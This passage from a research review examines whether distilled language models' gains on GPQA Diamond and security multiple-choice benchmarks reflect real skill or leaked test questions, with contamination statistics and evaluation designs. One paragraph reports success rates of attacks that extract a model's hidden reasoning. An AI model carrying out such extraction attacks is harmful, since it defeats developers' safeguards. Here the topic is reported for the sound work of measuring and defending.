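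GPQA did influence the data in another way. Early versions of the 8B student did badly on chemistry, so the developers increased the share of chemistry examples, and the GPQA score rose. Chemistry makes up nearly half of GPQA Diamond, with 93 questions to 86 in physics and 19 in biology (*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, 2026). The developers also used scores on some of the reasoning benchmarks to choose which saved version of a model to keep. Fan and colleagues likewise used scores on the tests they later reported when choosing how to filter each collection.

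Tuning of this kind can inflate a score even though it leaks no questions. If the GPQA scores of two equally good versions of a student typically differ by 1.7 points by chance, as the CHIMERA interval suggests, each score typically differs from the version's true level by about 1.2 points. The highest of five such scores will then be about 1.4 points too high on average.

The other sets resemble the test less. For the textbook part of MegaScience, Llama 3.3 70B extracted questions and answers from 12,800 university-level books, and DeepSeek-V3 filled in missing context and steps. For CHIMERA, GPT-5 wrote each PhD-level problem from only a topic, such as "Hodge theory", and each problem had to have one checkable answer. Two models then had to agree that the problem and answer were sound. CHIMERA's problems have no answer options, so training on them could not have taught student models option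 cues.

### What the contamination checks found

Fan and colleagues ran a stricter check than most developers do. For each training question, they found the five most similar items across 13 benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Llama 3.3 70B then judged whether any of the five was a paraphrase, and if so they removed the training question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on each collection with and without the flagged questions:

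| Collection | Questions checked | Flagged | Change after removal, five general science tests (points) | Change after removal, all 14 tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Science (NVIDIA) | 612,000 | 164,000 (27%) | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| TextbookReasoning | 729,000 | 77,000 (11%) | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| SCP-116K | 274,000 | 19,000 (7%) | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| NaturalReasoning | 1,146,000 | 66,000 (6%) | +0.3 | +0.3 |

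Fan and colleagues present the 27% for NVIDIA's set as leakage that n-gram filters had missed. But Bercovich and colleagues at NVIDIA say they followed the method of Yang and colleagues' 2023 paper on rephrased test items, which already combines an embedding search with a language-model judge.

The two checks could still give different results. Yang and colleagues' method starts from each test item and examines only the closest training questions, so it can miss some variations of an item when there are many. Fan and colleagues started from the training questions and also compared them with several medical exams. Bercovich and colleagues name only GPQA, MMLU and MMLU-Pro as examples of the tests they used.

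Many of the 164,000 flags may also be false. Fan and colleagues report no error rate for their judge, and it had five chances to flag each question. Suppose that it wrongly matched 5.5% of unrelated pairs, the highest error rate that Spiesberger and colleagues found for non-duplicates with their own judge. If the errors were independent, the share of clean questions removed would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)⁵ ≈ 25%

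That would account for nearly all the flags. The actual error rate could be much lower, but without a hand-checked sample, the 27% can't be used to estimate leakage. Fan and colleagues also don't say how many of the flagged questions matched GPQA.

### What happened after removal and retraining

Removing the flagged questions changed the scores very little. Fan and colleagues take the drops for three of the four collections as confirmation that their check found contaminated samples. The drops could also come from having less data or from chance. GPQA is one of the five tests in the general average, and its sampling error alone adds 0.6 to 0.9 points of noise to a change in that average.

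Another of their experiments serves as a rough control for size. The general average fell by 0.9 points when they kept a random 173,000 of the remaining 447,000 NVIDIA questions, and rose by 1.6 points when they instead kept the same number of harder questions. These ordinary changes to the training data affected the score more than removing the suspected leaks did.

The drop for SCP-116K is harder to dismiss, because removing only 7% of the data lowered the general average by 1.9 points. SCP-116K, a collection of web questions with R1 traces, may well contain leaked items, but nobody has tested whether removing the same number of questions at random would cause a similar drop.

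The published results do not give GPQA scores before removal. If the other four general tests had not changed, the drop for NVIDIA's set would mean a fall of 3.2 points on GPQA, or six questions, and the drop for SCP-116K a fall of 9.5 points. After removal, neither student scored above the official Qwen2.5-7B model on GPQA:

| Training data, flagged questions removed | MMLU-Pro (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | SuperGPQA (%) | SciBench (%) |
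|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (official instruction-tuned model) | 56.2 | 31.3 | 28.8 | 43.0 |
| Nemotron-Science | 62.9 | 29.3 | 31.1 | 23.4 |
| SCP-116K | 57.8 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 28.6 |
| NaturalReasoning | 52.8 | 31.3 | 25.8 | 40.8 |
| TextbookReasoning | 55.5 | 34.3 | 29.6 | 44.1 |
| MegaScience (selected mixture) | 59.2 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 48.8 |

Differences of one or two points are meaningful on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, where the standard error of a difference is about half a point, but not on GPQA.

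Fan and colleagues got a weak GPQA result from training on NVIDIA's set, but NVIDIA's own 8B student reached 53.5%. Bercovich and colleagues trained that student with added mathematics and code, and used a learning rate 20 times as high. They report that students need high learning rates to learn from long traces. A poor result after retraining may therefore reflect the training settings rather than the questions.

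### How many questions would have to leak?

In Wang, Li and colleagues' controlled experiment, leaking half of the GPQA questions added 3.6 points to Llama 3.1 8B's score and 9.2 to Qwen2.5-7B's. If the effect is proportional to the share of questions leaked, leaking all of them would add about 7 and 18 points, respectively.

NVIDIA's 8B student, which is based on the same Llama model, gained 28.2 points, and DeepSeek's gained 23.7. Leakage at either rate is too small to explain the whole gain. But this assumes that each leaked question appears about as often as in the experiment. NVIDIA's variations could have turned one leaked question into many, and its 8B student went through the reasoning data four times. Models trained only on the test can score over 90%, so there is no fixed limit on how much leakage can raise a score.

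For the smaller gains, the number of leaked questions needed to explain them is more informative. At the Qwen rate, s1's gain of 7.6 points would require about 80 leaked GPQA questions, or 8% of its training set, which is mostly mathematics. CHIMERA's gain of 4.3 points would require about 46.

It is unlikely that many GPQA Diamond questions leaked into CHIMERA. Zhu, Feng and colleagues found that no CHIMERA question shares a run of eight words with a GPQA Diamond question. They report an overlap of exactly zero, not just one below a threshold, so they could not have missed a match because it was a small part of a long text. But they compared only the questions, not the traces, and a paraphrase can avoid every eight-word match. For paraphrased questions to have leaked in large numbers, GPT-5 would have had to reproduce dozens of GPQA questions from memory, reworded and in free-answer form,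 when given only the names of topics.

### Gains that leaked GPQA questions cannot explain

The strongest evidence against leakage in CHIMERA comes from a student trained only on its mathematics questions, which make up 48% of the set. This student's GPQA score rose from 65.8% to 68.1% after fine-tuning, compared with 68.8% for a student trained on the full set. (The 70.1% in the first table includes a later stage of reinforcement learning.) Most of the improvement therefore occurred without any science questions. If leaked science questions had caused the gain, the mathematics student should not have improved nearly as much, although each of these differences is small enough to be due to chance.

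Exams held after the teachers' release provide another check for contamination, because the teachers cannot have memorized them. CHIMERA's teachers date from July and August 2025. On the November 2025 round of HMMT, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the student model scored 9.7 points higher after training (95% interval 1.5 to 18.9). On AIME 2026, it gained 1.8 points, which was not significant. Its gains on three older mathematics exams ranged from −0.3 to 6.5 points, so it did not improve more on the exams that could have leaked.

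The R1 students also did well on exams held after DeepSeek released them. On the first half of the 2025 AIME, the 8B student scored 40.0%, compared with 10.0% for the official Llama model. The difference is only 4.5 questions out of 15, but the students' results on later exams are consistent with it. On AIME 2026, the 8B student scored 39.5% and the 70B student 59.4%.

Both students had scored 10.6 points higher on AIME 2024, which came out before their training. Leakage could explain that difference, but the exams may also differ in difficulty, and with only 30 questions each, chance could affect the scores. The results show that the students learned to reason about new mathematics problems, but they cannot rule out leakage in a GPQA gain, because a training set can both teach reasoning and contain test items.

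Arabzadeh and colleagues more directly checked the larger collection from which the s1 recipe selects its 1,000 questions. They put the most relevant pieces of the collection's traces into the prompts of three strong models taking GPQA. If the traces had contained most of the answers, the scores should have risen sharply. They rose by only 1 to 2 points, about as much as with passages from Wikipedia. A wholesale leak is therefore very unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Traces that gave away a tenth of the answers would add only about 2 points to the score of a model that already gets 77%.

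### Learning the answer format

Some students score below chance, usually because they fail to give a usable answer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained a Llama student with 1 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and its GPQA score rose from 9.4% to 23.9%. This gain of 14.5 points is larger than several in the first table, but the final score was no better than chance, so the gain is not evidence of scientific knowledge.

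Distillation can also lead to lower scores on science multiple-choice tests. After training on MegaScience, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 15.2% on GPQA, half the official model's 30.3%. Fan and colleagues found that weaker students gave shortened or repetitive responses to hard questions. After ordinary sequence distillation, Zhu, Xie and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Qwen student improved from 64.1% to 74.5% on mathematics problems, but its GPQA score fell from 29.9% to 24.6%.

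A format effect is less likely in a student that starts well above chance, such as the one trained on CHIMERA. Zhu, Feng and colleagues also report that the share of GPQA questions this student answered correctly at least once in eight attempts rose from 81.5% to 90.7%, which they interpret as broader coverage of valid solutions. However, random guessing on a four-option test would score about 90% (1 − 0.75⁸) on this measure, so the increase may only mean that the student varies its answers more when it does not know the right one.

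Format is a more serious concern with NVIDIA's multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues trained a student model on them, and it scored 6.6 points higher than the official model on MMLU-Pro but 19.5 points lower on SciBench, a set of calculation problems without answer options. They attribute this to the format of the training data. SciBench also requires the correct unit, which could explain part of the loss, but the student scored 11 to 12 points lower on two mathematics tests that don't require units.

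Cues in the answer options may have contributed to the student's gain on MMLU-Pro, because language models wrote both NVIDIA's practice questions and many of MMLU-Pro's wrong options. The student did not improve on GPQA, where human experts wrote the options. This explanation is speculative, but testing the student on the options without the questions could check it.

### Longer reasoning

NVIDIA's students can switch their long reasoning on or off, so their scores show how much of the gain depends on it. These are the GPQA scores after fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning:

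| Student | Starting model (%) | Student, reasoning off (%) | Student, reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, 8B | 25.3 | 33.3 | 53.5 |
| Super, 49B | 50.5 | 46.6 | 63.8 |
| Ultra, 253B | 43.4 | 46.0 | 66.4 |

The two larger students scored about the same as the models they came from when reasoning was off. All three students scored 17 to 20 points higher with reasoning on. If they had memorized many GPQA answers, they should have recalled some of them with reasoning off too, as models that have memorized mathematics problems do. However, all 708,920 science examples were in reasoning mode, so the students might recall leaked material only in that mode.

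The Ultra model later went through reinforcement learning on science questions, and its score with reasoning off rose from 46.0% to 56.6%. Better knowledge, better short answers or leaked questions could each explain the increase.

Having a reasoning mode helps much more than writing more within it. *s1* stopped its model from finishing and appended the word "Wait" to keep it thinking, which raised its GPQA score from 56.6% to 59.6%, a gain of six questions, without further training. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that, on GPQA questions of medium difficulty, a 32-billion-parameter student of R1 used an average of 6,400 tokens for correct answers and 7,900 for wrong ones. The student also backtracked nearly twice as often when it was wrong, although this partly reflects which questions were hard for it.

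The kind of trace matters too. Zhu, Feng and colleagues sampled as many OpenThoughts questions as CHIMERA contains and had Qwen3-235B write new traces for them. The student trained on these scored 67.1% on GPQA, whereas training on the full set with its original traces had lowered the same model's score to 41.9%. The sample was much smaller, so the student also trained for far fewer steps, but it is hard to attribute the 25-point difference to the content of the questions, since both sets came from the same collection.

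### Knowledge from the traces

Real scientific knowledge should raise scores on several science tests, including those with no answer options. MegaScience comes closest to this pattern. Its 7B student scored higher than the official model on GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and SciBench. Its largest student, a 30B Qwen3 model, improved by 4.8 points on SuperGPQA and 9.7 on SciBench. Fan and colleagues had removed suspected paraphrases of all four tests, so these gains are unlikely to come mainly from leaked questions. They may come from the science in the textbooks or from generally better training than the official models received.

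*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probability of each sentence in a student's test answers under the teacher and under the student's original version. A sentence that is likely only under the teacher probably came from distillation. Applying this method to GPQA could show whether correct answers depend on facts from the teacher or on reasoning habits the student already had. It would not distinguish a general fact from one that the teacher learned from the test.

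### How large could the inflation be?

For the 8B students of R1, leakage probably explains only a minority of the gain. Even if every GPQA question leaked and the higher rate from the controlled experiment applied, about 10 of the 28 points gained by NVIDIA's student and 5 of the 24 gained by DeepSeek's would remain. At the rate for their own Llama model, about 21 and 16 points would remain. These are estimates, not strict bounds, because neither developer has shown how often a leaked question could have appeared. Part of the remainder may reflect the answer format, since the official Llama model scored at chance.

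CHIMERA's science and other non-mathematics questions added 0.7 points over training on mathematics alone. If that difference has the same standard error as the overall gain, its upper 95% limit is about 4 points. Leaked science questions are therefore unlikely to have inflated the score by more than 4 points, provided the non-mathematics questions did not otherwise lower it. This limit is larger than the 3-point gain from fine-tuning, so the scores alone cannot rule out leakage. The absence of shared wording makes an effect of less than one point more plausible.

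The MegaScience student's 5.1-point gain on GPQA comes from a single run and has a standard error of 4.7 points, so it is too imprecise to usefully limit how much of the gain could be due to contamination. Fan and colleagues could set such a limit with their retraining experiments if they reported GPQA separately, repeated each run and removed an equal number of unflagged questions for comparison. Even then, GPQA Diamond has too few questions to reveal modest inflation. At the precision of the CHIMERA comparison, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect would require about 1,100 questions, twice as many as the largest version of GPQA contains.

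## How far can gains on security multiple-choice tests be trusted?

GPQA Diamond has so few questions that chance could explain many of the gains developers report on it. Security tests often have 2,000 questions or more, so a five-point gain is usually outside the sampling error. But they have a different weakness, which is that language models generated many of the questions from the same public documents that developers use to train security models.

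### Who wrote the questions?

Expert academics and consultants wrote WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge whose biology questions contain so many shortcuts. They identified ways a model might help an attacker, then wrote questions such an attacker might face (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The 4,157 questions in biology, chemistry and computer security cost over $200,000 to develop. The security questions follow the stages of a cyberattack, and some ask the model to interpret source code or network packets, which requires more than recalling a sentence from a document.

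Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative than a high one. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working attack. Leakage is another reason to distrust a high score.

Developers of security models mostly report other tests. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions in *CyberMetric* (2024) from passages of standards, research papers, books and internet protocol documents. The test comes in versions of 80, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 questions, and accounts differ on how much humans checked them. Cisco's developers used only the 500-question version in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) because they considered the larger ones to be ChatGPT output without further human validation. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), which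 presents the CyberPal 2.0 models, describes the 2,000-question version as verified by human evaluators. Cisco's later *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) also uses that version.

GPT-4 wrote SecEval, a set of more than 2,000 questions that can have several correct options. It used open-licensed textbooks, official documentation and industry standards as sources, according to *CyberPal.AI* (2024). The survey *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes two versions of SecQA, one on basic security and a harder one on advanced topics. Another survey, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), lists a set written by GPT-4 that matches SecQA's description.

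CTIBench covers cyber threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. Its 2,500 multiple-choice questions include some from public quizzes, so some were probably online before the benchmark existed. CTIBench also has short-answer tasks, such as naming the type of weakness behind a vulnerability.

Language models helped write several newer tests of threat intelligence too. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a review of tests for police who respond to cyber incidents, reports that GPT models wrote most of the attack scenarios in one task on choosing countermeasures, with human review. GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the correct answers for another test, SEVENLLM. SecBench is an exception, because human experts wrote much of it for a question-design contest. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a security model, reports that SecBench has 44,823 multiple-choice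 questions in Chinese and English.

### A teacher can write test questions it has never seen

If a language model wrote the test, a teacher from the same family may produce very similar questions without having memorized any. Suppose a security guideline tells organisations to keep access logs for at least 90 days. GPT-4 might turn that passage into the test question "What is the minimum period for which an organisation should keep access logs?" and offer 30, 60, 90 and 180 days. If the developer of a student model gives the same guideline to another OpenAI model and asks for practice questions, that model will probably write nearly the same question, perhaps with the same wrong options. The passage supports only one or two obvious questions, and related models are likely to choose and phrase them alike.

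Most checks on the teacher would miss this. Asking the teacher to recite test items would reveal nothing, because it hasn't memorized any. A control using a teacher that never saw the test would also fail, because that teacher would write the same practice question. Comparing the training questions with the test items could still find the match, if the method detects paraphrases.

The student may also learn how the related model writes options. Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options made correct answers easier to spot in MMLU-Pro, and SecEval and CyberMetric may have the same flaw. Students of OpenAI models are the most likely to be affected on these two tests. The size of the effect is unknown, but researchers could estimate it by having several models write questions from SecEval's source documents and counting how many match questions in the test.

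### Studying the syllabus or copying the answer key

Public catalogues contain much of what security tests cover. CVE is the standard list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. CWE classifies the weaknesses behind them, such as storing passwords in readable form. ATT&CK describes attackers' techniques, and CAPEC describes common attack patterns. Both test writers and developers of security models start from these catalogues.

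Studying ATT&CK for a test about ATT&CK is legitimate, since security analysts need to know it. But the catalogue is finite, so a developer who has a teacher model write several questions about every entry will cover much of what could appear on any test, without copying any test items. Spiesberger and colleagues would count many of those questions as semantic duplicates. Under Angulo and colleagues' criterion, they become contamination only if the developer presents the score as evidence of more than knowledge of the catalogue.

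CTIBench's root-cause mapping task gives a model the description of a vulnerability and asks for its CWE type. The US National Vulnerability Database publishes both in the same CVE record, so a model trained on that record has seen the answer. Deleting the tested records from the training data removes only some of the risk, because security advisories and news reports repeat the same details. Companies also often disclose several nearly identical flaws together, so the record for one can reveal the answer for another.

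Study guides and practice questions for certification exams often paraphrase each other, and sometimes the exam itself. A developer who collects this material may end up with the passage that inspired a test item, a reworded copy of the item and the item itself, with no easy way to tell which is which.

### How MiST's developers removed test items

*MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) describes its checks in unusual detail. The researchers collected about 220,000 documents, including CVE records, ATT&CK and other catalogues, government standards and security reports. A teacher model, Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, turned these into about 1.2 million training texts: paraphrases, textbook-style chapters, short questions with answers, and explanations of security labels. It also wrote about 308,000 conversations for a later fine-tuning stage. The students were Qwen3 models with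 8 and 32 billion parameters. The teacher always had a source document in its prompt, so it had less need to write from memory.

Ovadia and colleagues took three measures against leakage. Before the teacher wrote anything, they deleted the CVE records that appear in two CTIBench tasks and the code records that share a fix with PrimeVul, a test of spotting vulnerable code. They never asked the teacher for multiple-choice questions, so that its texts would not teach the test format. Finally, they ran a 13-gram filter on the data for every training stage. They gathered the questions, instructions and reference answers of all their security tests, which came to 27,201 text segments with roughly 467,000 distinct 13-grams. They joined all the fields of each training sample into one text, including both sides of any conversation, and deleted the sample if it contained any of those 13-grams.

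Together, the measures removed more than 130,000 candidate samples, about 3.78% of the total. Most were texts the teacher had written from the attack and vulnerability catalogues.

This filter is stricter than the one Nguyen and colleagues used, which required three matches. Unlike Jaccard similarity, it detects a copied question however long the surrounding text is. Test questions often quote a catalogue's definitions, so the filter also deletes harmless passages that quote the same definitions, and the 3.78% therefore can't be read as a leakage rate.

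Like other 13-gram filters, this one misses reworded questions, and the teacher model in this pipeline mainly rewords documents. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out leakage of paraphrased test questions into the training data.

The paper also describes deleting CVE records for only some of its tests. The 466 true-or-false statements in the SECURE-KCV test also concern CVE records, but the paper does not list those records among the deletions. The 8B student improved by only 2.8 points on that test, however, so any that remained seem to have helped it little.

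### Where MiST improved

Ovadia and colleagues compared the finished 8B student with the official Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, and averaged five runs. The last column gives the reduction in wrong answers, which accounts for the different starting scores.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Qwen3-8B (%) | MiST-8B (%) | Fewer wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, multiple choice | mostly ATT&CK, CWE and CAPEC | 2,500 | 58.2 | 79.3 | 50 |
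| SECURE-MAET | ATT&CK | 1,072 | 83.8 | 94.3 | 65 |
| SECURE-CWET | CWE | 964 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 50 |
| AthenaBench, knowledge | threat intelligence | 3,000 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 44 |
| SecEval | general security | 2,189 | 66.7 | 71.5 | 14 |
| MMLU, computer security | general security | 100 | 78.0 | 83.4 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 2,590 | 77.1 | 89.8 | 55 |
| MMLU, all subjects | general knowledge | 14,042 | 73.4 | 74.9 | 6 |

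The 21-point gain on CTIBench is about 16 standard errors from zero, so chance can't explain it. Only the gain on MMLU's 100 security questions is within sampling error.

Among the security tests, the student improved most on those about catalogues in its training data. It gave roughly half as many wrong answers on the CTIBench, ATT&CK and CWE questions, but only 14% fewer on SecEval, which draws on textbooks and documentation. One would expect this pattern from a student trained thoroughly on the catalogues, whether or not its training data also included paraphrased test items.

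The ARC result complicates that explanation, because training on security texts should not halve the errors on a school science test. The cause may be the prompts, which on both ARC and CTIBench encourage reasoning before the answer. Ovadia and colleagues' scoring program takes the first valid letter from A to D, so it could mark a model wrong for discussing option A before choosing C. The MMLU and SecEval prompts call for only letters, and the gains on those tests are small. Part of the CTIBench gain may therefore come from responses that are easier to score.

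ARC is also an imperfect comparison. Its 2,590 questions match the combined size of the benchmark's training, validation and test splits, and the student's general instruction data may have included the training split. Rescoring the saved responses by the last answer letter in each would show how much answer format affects the scores.

Another experiment suggests that training on catalogue material explains only part of the gain. A student model given only the later fine-tuning, without the 1.2 million rewritten texts, scored about 74.1% on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions. Adding the rewritten texts raised the score by 4.8 points. General instructions made up 77% of the fine-tuning tokens, but the data also included the security conversations.

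The effect of practice is clearer on root-cause mapping. For some documents, the developers gave the teacher the correct labels, such as a vulnerability's CWE type, and asked it to explain them. Each explanation of a CVE record is in effect a worked solution to a root-cause question about a different vulnerability. Without these explanations, the student's score on root-cause mapping fell from 74.1% to 65.8%, while its multiple-choice score fell by only 0.6 points. Practice on the test's own task therefore accounts for about 8 of the 20.6 points the student gained on root-cause mapping after fine-tuning. That gain is ordinary learning if the tested vulnerabilities were new to the student, but it is little evidence of improvement in other kinds of security work.

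### Other security models under the same conditions

Ovadia and colleagues also ran the same tests on other developers' models. The last column shows accuracy on PrimeVul, a test of whether models can identify vulnerable code, when the models are told to reason step by step.

| Model | CTIBench, multiple choice (%) | CTIBench, root cause (%) | SecEval (%) | PrimeVul pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
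| Qwen3-8B (no security training) | 58.2 | 53.5 | 66.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Primus | 66.8 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 17.1 |
| RedSage-8B | 62.0 | 73.2 | 67.4 | 14.8 |
| MiST-8B | 79.3 | 73.9 | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 58.2 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 17.8 |
| Primus-8B | 54.7 | 67.2 | 60.9 | 13.4 |
| CyberPal 2.0, 20B | 73.8 | 72.8 | 67.1 | 14.1 |

The comparison with Qwen3-8B is most informative for the other three 8B models built on Qwen3. Foundation-Sec-8B and Primus-8B are Llama models, and the table does not include the Llama model they started from.

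RedSage's developers trained it on a large collection of security text and on conversations that AI agents generated. It scored 19.7 points higher than Qwen3-8B on root-cause mapping, but only 3.8 points higher on the multiple-choice questions and 0.7 points higher on SecEval. The largest of these gains is on the task whose answers come from a public database. It could come from a better ability to classify vulnerabilities or from recall of the tested CVE records, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Repeating the task with vulnerabilities disclosed after RedSage's training data ended would help to distinguish them.

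Primus, a collection of open security datasets from Trend Micro, includes reasoning data for distillation. The Qwen3 model in the table is probably the one that Ovadia and colleagues trained on Primus and their own source documents. It gained 8.6 points on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions but lost 4.9 on SecEval, so the two tests do not measure a single security skill. CTIBench is a fair test of student models trained on the Primus reasoning data only if none of its tasks supplied the questions used to produce that data. Those tasks already come with prompts and answers, which would make them convenient for collecting traces.

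Cisco trained a separate reasoning version of Foundation-Sec, which is not in the table, and tested it on four CTIBench tasks, CyberMetric, SecBench, SecEval, MMLU's security questions and two private tests. Private questions are less likely to reach a teacher's training data through the web, but outsiders cannot check them. They can also still overlap with the training data if one team draws both from the same catalogues. One of the private tests has only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. Cisco used 1,225 SecEval questions and Ovadia and colleagues used 2,189, so their SecEval scores are not directly comparable.

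The first CyberPal models were trained and tested on closely matching tasks. Their developers wanted them to learn how entries in different catalogues relate, such as whether a vulnerability belongs to a particular CWE type. The developers then built a test in which the model sees two entries and two explanations, one for and one against a connection, and must choose the correct explanation. A high score shows that the training met its goal, but an outside test would be better evidence of general security skill.

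### OpenAI's comparison of exact traces and visible output

Companies with closed models usually hide the exact reasoning and show users a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an internal study of whether the hidden reasoning gives a student more cyber capability. All the students started from the same pretrained model. Some learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users can normally see, and others learned from the teacher's exact traces. The teacher's tasks involved programming and defensive security, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

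After fine-tuning, student models trained on the exact traces usually scored higher on cyber benchmarks, but reinforcement learning then mostly removed that lead. OKDIARIO reports that these students then stayed ahead only at the largest compute budget tested and fell behind at smaller ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes this as the inference budget, the amount of computation a student may use while answering. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills.

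Neither news account mentions a control for leakage. If both groups learned from the same tasks, the design partly controls for it, because any test questions among those tasks would help both groups. It would not control for test content that appears only in the exact traces, such as a known solution that a teacher might recall while reasoning but the summary might omit. OpenAI, unlike outsiders, could run a clean-teacher control.

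The results are some evidence that leaked answers aren't the main cause of the gains. Lan and colleagues found that memorized answers help most when a model has little room to reason. After reinforcement learning, OpenAI's student models trained on exact traces showed the opposite pattern and led only when they could use the most compute. A more likely explanation is that they had learned a longer style of reasoning, which helps if there is room to finish it and otherwise wastes compute. This argument doesn't apply to the lead they had right after fine-tuning.

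OpenAI tested attacks that try to extract a model's exact reasoning from an earlier request. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers who distill from OpenAI's newest models will therefore mostly have to rely on visible output. In the study, students trained on only visible output matched or beat the other students at most of the compute levels tested after reinforcement learning.

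### Do the gains extend to hands-on work?

How useful or dangerous a security model is depends on what it can do with real code and systems. Of the tests that Ovadia and colleagues ran, PrimeVul comes closest to measuring this. Each of its 435 pairs contains a vulnerable function from a real C or C++ program and the corrected version, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both correctly.

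MiST-8B gained 21.1 points on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions but only 2.0 points on PrimeVul with step-by-step reasoning, a gain within sampling error. The 32B student gained 14.3 points on the CTIBench questions and lost 1.0 point on PrimeVul. What these students learned for the multiple-choice test barely helped them with PrimeVul's task of telling vulnerable code from corrected code.

With a direct yes-or-no prompt, the 8B student's PrimeVul score rose from 2.0% to 10.0%, which looks more encouraging. But a model that can't tell the two functions apart, and calls each one vulnerable with probability p, gets a pair right with probability

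p(1 − p) ≤ 0.25

Flipping a coin would therefore score 25%, more than any model in the table above. A model that gives its usual answer 98% of the time scores 2%, and one that does so 89% of the time scores 10%. The student may have gained only by varying its answers more.

There is some evidence that security training makes later fine-tuning more effective. When Ovadia and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen and MiST models on PrimeVul's own training data, the MiST models improved more than the Qwen models at both sizes. Their earlier security training did little on its own, but it may have given them background knowledge that helps once they are fine-tuned on the task.

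Other developers train students directly on hands-on work. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a secret string called the flag. Two teachers, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, solved 274 challenges. The developers fine-tuned Qwen3 students with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 486 successful attempts, at most two per challenge. This limit keeps easy challenges, and any that a teacher had memorized, from dominating the data.

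Hands-on tests can leak as well. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), another project that trains security agents, describes a benchmark of 200 challenges from a student competition held between 2017 and 2023. Players often publish their solutions after such events, sometimes with the flag, so a teacher model may have already learned how to solve a challenge. Unless the student model has memorized the flag, it must still carry out the steps on a live system, so its score is harder to inflate than a multiple-choice score.

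There appears to be no security model with published multiple-choice and capture-the-flag scores from both before and after distillation. The only direct comparison is therefore between MiST's multiple-choice and PrimeVul scores, and it gives little reason to think that a large multiple-choice gain means a comparable gain in practical skill. A developer could provide the missing scores by testing the CTF-Dojo students and their starting models on CTIBench, and the MiST models on the capture-the-flag challenges.

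## How can an evaluator separate learned skill from leaked answers?

To measure inflation, an evaluator needs to know what the student would have scored if nothing had leaked. Nobody can observe that score, but six designs can help estimate it. The table shows which leaks each design can reveal. A "yes" means the inflation would show up, though the evaluator may not be able to tell which leak caused it.

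| Design | Test questions in the developer's list | Test content written by the teacher | Data laundering | Shallow generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched fresh test | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Altered versions of old questions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Control benchmark from the same field | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clean-teacher control | no | yes | yes | if the teacher caused it |
| Retraining without suspected items | if a search found them | if a search found it | no | if the removed items caused it |
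| Private test, compared with a public one | yes | yes | yes | no |

### A matched fresh test

A matched fresh test consists of new questions that are as hard as the old ones. An earlier example is GSM1K, which Lan and colleagues used as their clean benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built it to match GSM8K. They showed human annotators three GSM8K problems and asked for new ones that took the same number of steps. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the intended solution, and the researchers discarded problems for which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after this check, a quality audit and a final selection that matched the size of the answers to GSM8K's.

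GSM1K's creators used three tests to check how closely it matches GSM8K. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1K, people picked out the GSM1K problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1K problems. Two language models from before GSM8K's release scored about the same on both sets. This last test is the most useful one for evaluators to copy, because models and people don't always find the same questions hard.

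The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1K than on GSM8K, and nearly all sizes of the Phi and Mistral models showed a gap. The frontier models of the time showed little or none. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that strong models had learned arithmetic well enough to solve new problems, whether or not they had seen the GSM8K problems. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and that its developer is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. A small gap therefore shows that the public score is a fair guide to performance on new questions of the same kind, but it doesn't rule out a leak.

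Nobody appears to have built such a careful match for GPQA or for a security test, but some exams and databases supply new questions every year. *PersianMedQA* (2025), for example, collects Iranian medical residency exams from 2011 to 2024. Models did as well on the last two years of exams as on earlier ones, although most of the models' training data ended before the later exams. The comparison assumes that the exams did not become easier.

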